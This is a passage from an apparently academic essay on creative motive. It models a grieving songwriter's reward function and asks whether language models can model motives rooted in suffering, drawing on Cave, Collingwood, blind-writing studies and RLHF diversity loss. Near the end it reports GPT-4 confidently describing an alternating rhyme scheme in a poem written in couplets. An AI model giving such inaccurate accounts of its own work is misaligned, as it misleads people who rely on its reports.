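Mountaineers are a useful comparison because they choose hardship in advance and pay for it. In *Because It Is There*, the economist Loewenstein (1999) presented them as a challenge to utility theory. Economists usually suppose that people get utility from consuming things, but serious climbers face cold, hunger, exhaustion, a risk of frostbite and a high chance of dying. Loewenstein read climbers' accounts of their expeditions and found little that sounded like pleasure. He considered other motives, including the wish to prove something to oneself, finish what one has started, master a skill and find meaning.

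A utility function could represent any of these motives, so Loewenstein challenges the usual assumption about where the utilities come from. His evidence is limited because people who write books about climbing have survived it and probably liked it more than those who gave it up. Climbers are also poor at explaining their motives. Thackray, in *The Psychological Utility of Mountaineering*, interprets George Mallory's famous answer, "Because it is there", as a "cry of despair" at being unable to give a better one.

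We can learn more about climbers' motives from what they accept and refuse than from their explanations. Few would take a helicopter to the summit, which would remove the climb, but nearly all wear warm boots, which reduce the pain and leave the climb intact. So most climbers seem to value the difficulty and see the pain as a drawback.

Danger is a less clear case. *A Plea for Risk* argues that the risks of mountaineering can be part of what justifies it. A climber who agreed could still carry a rope, because a climb might need some risk without more risk making it better.

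### Effort as a cost and as a value

Psychologists have found the same mixture of attitudes in experiments. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews evidence that people and other animals both avoid effort and value it. Rats learn to avoid the arm of a maze that takes more work, and people accept smaller rewards to avoid hard thinking. Yet people will pay more for furniture they have assembled than for the same furniture assembled by an expert. Rats value food more when they have had to work hard for it, and many species will work for food even when identical food is available without effort.

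People may value a result more after working for it because they want to justify the effort. This is unlikely to explain why locusts show a similar effect. An animal that is tired and hungry after working may instead find food more valuable by contrast. Effort may also become rewarding because it has often come before a reward. Children who were rewarded for difficult tasks later worked harder at unrelated ones.

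Inzlicht and colleagues give a formula for the expected value of an effort:

EV(effort) = Σ [probability of outcome given the effort × value of outcome] + value of effort

Effort can add value in either part of this formula. It may make a successful result more valuable, or it may be rewarding whatever the result. Suppose a finished song is worth 10 to the songwriter, a failed one is worth nothing, and the effort subtracts 2 either way. If effort makes success more valuable, it might also add 6 when the song comes together. If effort is rewarding whatever the result, it might instead add 3 whether or not the song comes together.

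| Chance that the song comes together | Effort makes a finished song more valuable | Effort is rewarding in itself |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.5 × 16 − 2 = 6 | 0.5 × 10 + 3 − 2 = 6 |
| 10 per cent | 0.1 × 16 − 2 = −0.4 | 0.1 × 10 + 3 − 2 = 2 |

When the chance is 50 per cent, both versions predict the same choice. When it falls to 10 per cent, she gives up if effort only makes a finished song more valuable, but carries on if effort is rewarding in itself. Inzlicht and colleagues find more support for the idea that effort makes its products more valuable. Most of that research measured how people felt about things they had already worked for. Such feelings can explain why the songwriter is proud of a verse, but they explain why she started it only if she expected them.

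Research on charity is closer to her case because it concerns effort that people have not yet made. People give more to a cause when the fundraising event is a five-mile run than when it is a picnic. In another experiment, they gave more when they also had to hold their hands in ice water. But people are less likely to take part in a strenuous fundraiser when there is an obvious, effortless way to raise money for the same cause. Inzlicht and colleagues suggest that the effort then feels meaningless.

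That last finding counts against a simple explanation of the songwriter's refusal. If hardship gave her work meaning only in the way it gives meaning to a charity run, the offer of an easier way should tempt her. The comparison is imperfect, though, because grief, unlike effort, is something that happens to people.

### The painkiller test

Suppose the drug removes the pain of grief for one morning and has no other effect, and the songwriter believes this. She would keep her memories and judgment, find the verse just as hard to write, and end up with the same words and tune. Whether she takes the drug depends on how pain enters her reward.

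Let w be 1 if she spends the morning on the song and 0 if she takes the morning off. Let p be 1 if she is in pain and 0 if she isn't. Here are three possible reward functions:

- Pain is only a cost: 12w − 5p
- Pain is valuable in itself: 4w + 3p
- Pain is valuable only as part of this work: 4w − 2p + 5wp

| Morning | Pain is only a cost | Pain is valuable in itself | Pain is valuable only as part of this work |
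|---|---|---|---|
| Song, with pain | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Song, with the painkiller | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Morning off, with pain | −5 | 3 | −2 |
| Morning off, without pain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before anyone offers her the drug, the three functions are hard to tell apart. All three assign a value of 7 to a painful morning working on the song, so if the advertising work is worth 6, she will turn it down under any of them.

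Whether she takes the drug depends on how she values pain. If pain only reduces her reward, she takes it, and her reward rises from 7 to 12. She is then like the climber who wears warm boots, and the desire to overcome resistance would also lead us to expect this. If pain is valuable in itself, she refuses the drug, but she also prefers a painful morning off to a painless one, so she should be seeking pain outside her work too. If pain is valuable only as part of this work, she refuses the drug while writing but welcomes relief at other times.

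The last pattern needs the term 5wp, which is the reward for pain and work together. Separate rewards for work and pain would fail for the same reason as separate rewards for the painter's two panels. With separate rewards, she would refuse the drug on a working morning only if pain had a higher reward than no pain, and accept it on a morning off only if pain had a lower one. A Markov reward can include the combination of pain and work because, unlike the two panels, they occur at the same time.

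The function still needs some changes. If p can be 2, meaning her grief is twice as painful, a morning on the song is worth 4 − 4 + 10 = 10, and the songwriter should welcome a drug that doubled her grief. We can prevent this by counting at most one unit of pain in the combined term. Doubled grief then gives 4 − 4 + 5 = 5, and she refuses to have her grief either dulled or increased. Inzlicht and colleagues suspect that charity events work similarly, since making a run longer does not seem to raise donations much further.

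The kind of pain also matters. Under the current function, she could exchange her grief for an equally severe toothache and go on writing with no loss of reward. She would find that exchange absurd, so p has to stand for grief over her brother, not pain in general.

### Her reason and its effect on her choices

With these changes, the third function describes the songwriter well if she would accept the drug on a morning off. If she refused it even then because any relief seemed disloyal, the function would have to reward her grief for its connection to her brother rather than to the song.

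If she does accept it on mornings off, several motives would still produce the same numbers. She might like to think of herself as an artist who suffers for her work. She might be punishing herself for neglecting her brother. Or she might think that a song written without pain would be untrue to her loss. As with loyalty and guilt, changing what she believes could help distinguish these motives.

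The third motive concerns more than the words and tune, which would be the same with or without the drug. The songwriter's song is partly about her brother and partly about what his death is to her, and she does not want to sing about a grief she has arranged not to feel. A sceptic could say the song would be just as true if she took the drug, but two people can send identical letters of condolence when only one of them is sorry.

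If this is her reason, it is misleading to say that she values the pain. Someone who insists on hearing the truth about a serious illness does not value the distress it causes. We can write the songwriter's reward in another way, with pain always costing 2 and an untrue song costing 5:

9w − 2p − 5w(1 − p)

Multiplying this out gives 4w − 2p + 5wp, which is the same function as before. In the first version, pain adds a bonus when she is writing. In the second, pain never adds to the reward, and she puts up with it because the song would otherwise be false. Her choices about the drug fit both descriptions equally well, but only the second resembles what she would say.

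The descriptions lead to different predictions for cases outside the table. Suppose that ten years later her grief has faded by itself, and she sits down to write about her brother again. Someone offers her a drug that would bring the old pain back for the morning. If pain earns a bonus when she writes, the drug raises her reward from 4 to 7, and she should take it. If she minds an untrue song, she has no reason to take it, because a calm song would now be true to what she feels. Her reward would be 9 without the drug and 7 with it.

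A modeller can change the function to cover this case by applying the penalty only when a drug, rather than time, has removed the grief. But nothing in the original function implied that drugs and time should be treated differently. The modeller would have to learn that from the songwriter's reason, by understanding what she thinks would make a song untrue.

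## Can a system that does not suffer model a motive that comes from suffering?

In January 2023 a reader in New Zealand asked the chatbot ChatGPT for a song in the style of the musician Nick Cave and sent it to Cave. Cave (2023) replied in an open letter that the song was terrible. He argued that a machine could never write a genuine song, even if nobody could hear the difference, because songs arise out of suffering and data doesn't suffer.

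Cave makes three separate complaints. The first, that the song is terrible, is a judgment about one output, and a better program might write a better song. The second, that a perfect imitation would not be genuine, is a claim about where songs have to come from. The third, that the machine has endured nothing, is a claim about which motives it can have. Cave could be right on all three counts even if the program were an excellent model of why he writes, because a model need not have the motive it represents. The writer hired to finish the songwriter's song may understand very well that she misses her brother, even though he doesn't miss him.

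Cave thinks a great song departs from everything its writer has done before, and calls writing one an "act of self-murder". If so, he would try not to write a song "in the style of Nick Cave" next, and a program that had learned his whole catalogue might predict his next album badly. A devoted fan who had suffered a great deal would have the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the novelty of the album, whatever the forecaster feels.

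### Judging the writing blind

Cave knew that a machine had written the song, which may have affected his opinion of it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon ran a blind test. They asked writers with postgraduate training in creative writing, and three commercial language models, for passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 readers, some of them trained writers, chose between the human and machine passages.

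When the researchers gave the models only instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and a higher figure favours the machine. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors, the trained readers preferred the machine's passages, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for fidelity to the author's style.

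The extra training did not make ChatGPT suffer, so a lack of suffering can't explain why the earlier passages were worse. But the task suited a machine. The styles already existed, the passages were short, and the human writers were also imitating someone else, so they had no more personal reason to write than the model did. We can therefore learn little from the study about whether a machine could find a new style, which is what Cave values most.

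Cave even liked one line of the machine's song, about having the fire of hell in one's eyes, and admitted it was "kind of true" of him. His reaction shows that a line can fit a person's feelings even if it was produced without them.

### Predicting people without assuming what they want

A language model gives a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Franceschelli and Musolesi explain that engineers train it to give high probabilities to the words that actually follow in a large collection of writing. This training doesn't require the model to treat writers as optimisers.

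Suppose the words "I wrote this song for" have only two possible continuations, "him" and "money". In the training text, "him" follows 70 per cent of the time. The model gives "him" a probability of q and "money" a probability of 1 − q. A standard measure of error is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that appeared, so the average error is

error = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

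| Probability the model gives to "him" | Average error |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

The error is lowest when 0.7/q equals 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7. A model that gave the more common word a probability above 0.7 would have a higher error.

The best value of q is 0.7 whatever people's reasons for writing "him". It would be the same if seven writers in ten were grieving and the others needed money for rent, if every writer were maximising a utility function, or if most were repeating something they once read in an interview. Unlike an algorithm that infers rewards from behaviour, a model that only predicts text does not have to assume how people turn rewards into choices.

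A system that does not suffer may still have to pick up signs of motive, because they help with prediction. Suppose half the songs come from bereaved writers, who write "him" 95 per cent of the time, and half from commercial writers, who do so 45 per cent of the time. Together they write "him" 70 per cent of the time. A model that can't tell the two groups apart has an error of 0.61. A model that can use the earlier lines to tell them apart has an error of 0.20 for the bereaved writers and 0.69 for the commercial ones, or about 0.44 on average. Training therefore favours any internal change that helps the model distinguish the two groups.

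This is a good reason to expect that a system without feelings can model some motives that come from suffering. That expectation also fits the tests of an early version of GPT-4 that Langland-Hassan describes in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*. The model suggested plausible reasons why an employee might avoid a piece of work and later boast to a colleague about not doing it.

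### What never reaches the page

Training rewards a model for distinguishing two motives only if they lead to different text. If loyal writers and guilty writers produced the same words in the same contexts, a model that separated them would predict the text no better than one that didn't. The songwriter's finished song doesn't record the drug she refused or the 39 versions of a line that she rejected. Her diary might, but most people don't keep one. A model also learns how people describe grief, which may differ from how grief motivates them. If every bereaved musician tells interviewers that the album was "for him", a model can learn to predict the phrase without learning what part grief played in making the album.

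Another problem is that a model trained on records of what happened may not know what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose a drug that dulls grief has no effect on whether people finish their songs, but the people who take it are mostly those whose grief is severe:

| | Took the drug | Finished a song | Didn't take it | Finished a song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe grief | 80 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
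| Mild grief | 20 | 12 | 80 | 48 |
| Total | 100 | 28 | 100 | 52 |

If the text mentions the drug but not the severity of the grief, the best prediction is a 28 per cent chance of a finished song for someone who took the drug and 52 per cent for someone who didn't. These predictions are accurate for people like those in the records. But if a doctor gave the drug to people chosen at random, it would not change their chances of finishing a song. Someone who used the model's predictions to advise the songwriter would give her a bad reason to refuse the drug.

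Text includes reports of experiments, so a language model can learn about some interventions without carrying them out. These reports help much more with questions about people in general than with questions about one songwriter, since nobody has published an experiment on what she does when a friend proves that her brother never rang.

### From people in general to one person

Several studies have tested how well language models predict individual people's behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained an existing language model on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of participants it had not seen in training better than models that psychologists had designed for that kind of task.

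It is less clear that Centaur understands what the participants were trying to do. Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) replaced the description of the task with a misleading instruction to keep giving the same answer. A person who understood this instruction would have predicted the same answer every time, but on some tasks Centaur still predicted the participants' original choices well. This suggests that it was relying partly on patterns in the sequence of choices.

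In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues simulated 1,052 Americans individually. They gave a language model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each person and asked it to answer a social survey as that person would. The model matched about 69 per cent of the participants' answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81 per cent of their own earlier answers. Dividing the first figure by the second, the researchers describe the simulations as 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves.

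That figure may overstate how well the simulations capture individuals, since many survey answers are easy to guess from someone's age, politics and religion. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*. They built simulations from detailed earlier data about each person and compared simulated and human answers in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation averaged only about 0.2. The simulated answers also varied less than the human ones, and the detailed personal data did little to improve predictions of a particular person's exact answer.

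Newer models may do better, but none of these studies concerned people making art over months. The studies suggest that a system that can describe much of what bereaved songwriters tend to do could still predict poorly what this songwriter will do with her second verse.

### Ratings and the loss of variety

The language models most people use have had further training after learning to predict text. In one common method, people rate the model's answers and engineers adjust it to produce answers that would get high ratings. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from what it has already learned.

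In the two-word example, suppose raters give "him" one point more than "money" because a song for a lost brother is more touching than a song for cash. With a standard penalty of strength β, the best response is to multiply the odds of "him" by e raised to the power of the rating difference divided by β. If β is 0.5, the odds rise from 7:3 to about 17:1, so the model writes "him" about 95 per cent of the time. Its error in predicting what real songwriters wrote rises from 0.61 to 0.91. Although the raters preferred "him" only slightly, the tuned model rarely represents songwriters who needed the money.

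*Verbalized Sampling* (2025), by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, measured a loss of this kind. They asked a family of open models to continue poems and compared versions saved at successive stages of training. The tuned version kept only about 24 per cent of the original's variety. The researchers trace part of the loss to the raters, who tend to prefer familiar text. When the researchers asked the tuned model for several poems at once, each with its probability, it kept about 67 per cent. Much of the variety was therefore still in the model, although an ordinary request no longer brought it out.

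Models from different companies also produce similar output. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models. Most compared time to a river, and most of the rest compared it to a weaver. This study can't show how much of the similarity came from tuning, because the models were also trained on much of the same text.

This is a serious loss for a model of creative motives, because the songwriter is trying to find out how her grief differs from other people's, while tuning favours the grief that most raters would recognise.

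### Thinking someone else's thought

Even perfect prediction might fall short of understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Collingwood thought a historian can't understand what people did by describing it from outside, and must bring their thoughts to life in the reader's own mind, which he called re-enactment. To understand why Caesar crossed the Rubicon, for example, a historian has to think through Caesar's situation and see why crossing made sense to him. By this standard, a system that predicts which line the songwriter will cross out has not yet understood why the songwriter does it.

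But Collingwood limited re-enactment to thought. He argued in *The Idea of History* (1946) that a sensation or feeling belongs to the moment in which someone has it, whereas a thought can occur again in another mind. A student who follows one of Euclid's proofs thinks what Euclid thought. Someone who feels no grief could likewise follow the songwriter's reasoning when she crossed out the line about her brother being at peace because it was false.

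Collingwood's theory of art is more demanding. In it, the artist and the audience come to know an emotion together, and the audience does so by imagining it. If imagining an emotion requires some capacity to feel, a system without feelings could follow the songwriter's reasons for revising the song but couldn't take part in the song as Collingwood thought a listener should.

In "The Function of General Laws in History" (1942), the philosopher Carl Hempel rejected the demand for re-enactment, arguing that imagining oneself in someone else's place is only a way of arriving at hypotheses. A historian who can't imagine being a paranoid ruler may still be able to explain what the ruler did using what psychologists know about paranoia. Similarly, a doctor who has never had a migraine can learn what triggers migraines and what patients will want to do about them.

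William Dray defended a version of Collingwood's view in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957). He thought that explaining an action often means showing why it was appropriate, given what the agent believed and wanted, and that a general law doesn't show this. A rule that bereaved writers tend to delete comforting lines would predict the songwriter's deletion but wouldn't explain what was wrong with the line.

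Dray seems right about this, but his point shows a need for judgment more than for shared feeling. Someone has to see that a false line fails as a memorial, and people who have never lost a brother can see it. They don't know what the loss is like, though, so a fortunate 20-year-old might make mistakes such as expecting the songwriter to be grateful for a cheerful evening out. She could correct him, and other bereaved people could have warned him. A system that has never felt anything depends entirely on such warnings, so its understanding will be worst where people have found grief hardest to describe.

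### Does creativity need an agent?

Cave's complaint that a machine has endured nothing is partly about agency, since he describes an artist struggling against her own limits. Philosophers dispute a related question, whether a machine can be creative at all. Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, trace the doubts to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She thought it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", because it could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

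Her objection applies better to a program that follows a list of instructions than to a modern network. Langland-Hassan points out that whoever writes such a list has already done the interesting part, whereas the programmers of a trained network never write down the rules it ends up using, and may never know them. Its designers and users also cannot always foresee what it will produce. Pearson and colleagues use this unpredictability to answer the suggestion that the creativity in a machine's work belongs to the people who built or prompted it.

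Stokes and Paul raise a different objection, that real creativity expresses agency. Berys Gaut, who gave the example of the spilled paints, also argues that a tree isn't creative for producing an elegant canopy, because it has no beliefs or desires and so isn't acting. Stokes and Paul think calling a sunset creative would be nonsense for a similar reason.

Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, agrees that creativity requires agency and adds that it also requires curiosity, a motivation to pursue things like knowledge and understanding. She compares two carpenters who each build a beautiful dollhouse. One follows a detailed plan from a library book, while the other starts with a vague idea and works out the rest along the way. Brainard thinks only the second carpenter is creative, because only that carpenter is exploring and so finds something out. She allows that the language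 models of 2023 could produce new things, perhaps even things of value to knowledge, but argues that they had neither agency nor curiosity.

Brainard's account fits the songwriter, who wants to know what her brother's death means to her. Giving a machine a reward for learning would not obviously satisfy Brainard, because someone would still have to show that the reward amounts to a motivation.

Langland-Hassan doubts that creative people need to intend what they create. He quotes Paul Simon, who deliberately avoids thinking about what a song should say, and Neil Young, who stops writing as soon as he notices himself thinking. Their songs are still not accidental, just as the notes of a guitar tuned to an open chord harmonise because of the tuning, without the player having to intend each one. Langland-Hassan thinks Young's experiences and genes have tuned him in a comparable way, and that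 training tunes a network.

These musicians are weaker evidence than they seem. Young sits down to write, notices that he is forcing it, stops, and starts again when an idea comes. He may not intend a particular verse, but he controls the process around it quite carefully. The songwriter didn't plan the line she shouted after the funeral, but she deliberately decides whether to keep it in the song.

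Pearson and colleagues think tuning isn't enough either, because a well-tuned machine might produce one painting and break down, or produce the same painting forever. They propose that creativity is an ability. When we call something creative, we infer that it is organised so that it could keep producing new and valuable things, and not merely at random. An intention is good evidence of this ability, as are repeated success, knowledge of what a system was designed to do, and signs that it adapts to obstacles. On this view, the spilled paints weren't a creative act because the person who knocked them over probably couldn't produce another good picture that way.

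Suppose, though, that a gifted painter knocks over the paints and the spill makes a picture. She has the ability, but the picture isn't an example of it. Pearson and colleagues can exclude the picture because their definition requires the ability to be the main cause of the work. That condition rules out many of the same accidents as requiring an intention did, and it is easier to apply to a machine.

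They also rely on how people talk. The phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books and news stories, and they think a theory of creativity should explain this instead of calling it a mistake. But their counts stop in 2022, and they concede that some of the writers may have been denying that AI is creative. Others may have meant only AI used for creative work. Brainard notes that people call a painter's brush a creative tool without thinking it has ideas.

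Another defence of machine creativity is that agency needs goals but not consciousness. According to Pearson and colleagues, Tom McClelland, who also thinks AI can be creative, observes that defenders give up nothing by saying this, but that it leads to a "dialectical stalemate". Their opponents can reply that they meant conscious agency. We could accept either side's answer and still not know whether a machine can model the songwriter's motive. A machine might be creative, if Pearson and colleagues are right, without having a motive like hers. Even a machine that is not creative on Gaut's view could still predict what she will do, and perhaps explain why.

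Asking a language model why it wrote something doesn't settle whether it had a motive. When Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 to explain a poem it had written, it confidently listed its artistic decisions, including the use of an alternating rhyme scheme, although the poem was in couplets. People also give false accounts of their own work, but a language model has learned from thousands of accounts by artists and could produce a plausible one whether or not it had made any decisions.

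### What a machine makes and how it makes it

Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish the creativity of an output, which anyone can judge by looking at it, from the creativity of the process and the person behind it. A pearl can be new, valuable and surprising even though the oyster had no purpose in making it. They think agents based on language models already produce creative outputs, within limits, but lack much of what makes a process creative.

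The limits they have in mind come from the philosopher Margaret Boden, who described three forms of creativity:

- Combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way.
- Exploring what an existing style allows.
- Changing the style so that ideas nobody could have had before become possible.

Franceschelli and Musolesi think that current agents can combine and explore but can't transform. Their examples of transformation include a new programming paradigm and an unprecedented artistic style. An agent built on a language model chooses its words and actions by sampling from a model of human language. They therefore expect it to stay within what people have already made possible, unless further training pushes it beyond that.

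Sampling is a weaker constraint than this suggests. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's songs is good and departs from every existing style. A batch of 50,000 would then have more than a 99 per cent chance of including at least one such song. It would be hard to recognise, because a judge trained on existing styles might reject it. So the obstacle may be the standard for choosing between songs, which is also what the songwriter finds hardest.

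The exception for further training is also large, as the game of Go shows. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Langland-Hassan quotes the record producer Rick Rubin, who attributes its originality to having learned without human examples. That is true of a later version, but the program that played Lee first learned to predict human moves and then improved by playing against itself. In the second game it made a famous move that, according to its developers, its model of human play had given about a one in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. It still chose the move because it had also learned to estimate which positions lead to a win. Optimisation took it beyond imitation. However, Go has a clear definition of winning, and nobody has defined success for a song about a dead brother.

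Franceschelli and Musolesi mention a result that is harder to fit with their view. GPT-5.2 found a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in simpler expressions, and a related version of the model reached the same formula and proved it. They say this extends a known pattern but doesn't transform the field. They may be right, but they also say that nobody knows how to test reliably for transformation. Without a reliable test, a critic can reclassify each new success as exploration, so the claim that machines can't transform a field is hard to refute and shouldn't carry much weight as a prediction. The experiment with the award-winning authors already counts against their related claim that outputs tend to become bland without a specific and original prompt, since training on one author's books was enough to change the result.

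Their points about process are stronger. They argue that an agent's experiences usually don't change the language model inside it, even if the agent saves notes and reads them later. Writing about the day she and her brother got lost changed what the songwriter wanted from the song, and presumably what she will want from the next one. A system could imitate that change by keeping a note that her standard had changed. Whether its own standard had changed would depend on how much the note affected everything else it did.

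### What a listener wants from a song

Cave's claim that a matching song still wouldn't be genuine doesn't depend on any of these limits. Langland-Hassan, who is otherwise optimistic about machines, comes close to this claim when he says that people are interested in what they can learn from a work about the individual who made it. He thinks general-purpose models may lack an individual perspective because they learn from nearly everything on the internet, and that models trained on a narrower selection might seem to have one. The models trained on a single author's books are of this kind, but the perspective readers recognised in those passages was the author's.

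Suppose the songwriter's mother receives a recording of a song identical to the one her daughter wrote, then learns that a program produced it from a description of the family. The song would still be true about her son, and she might still find it beautiful and play it at the anniversary. But she had taken it as a sign of how her daughter was coping, and she would now have to ask her daughter to find out.
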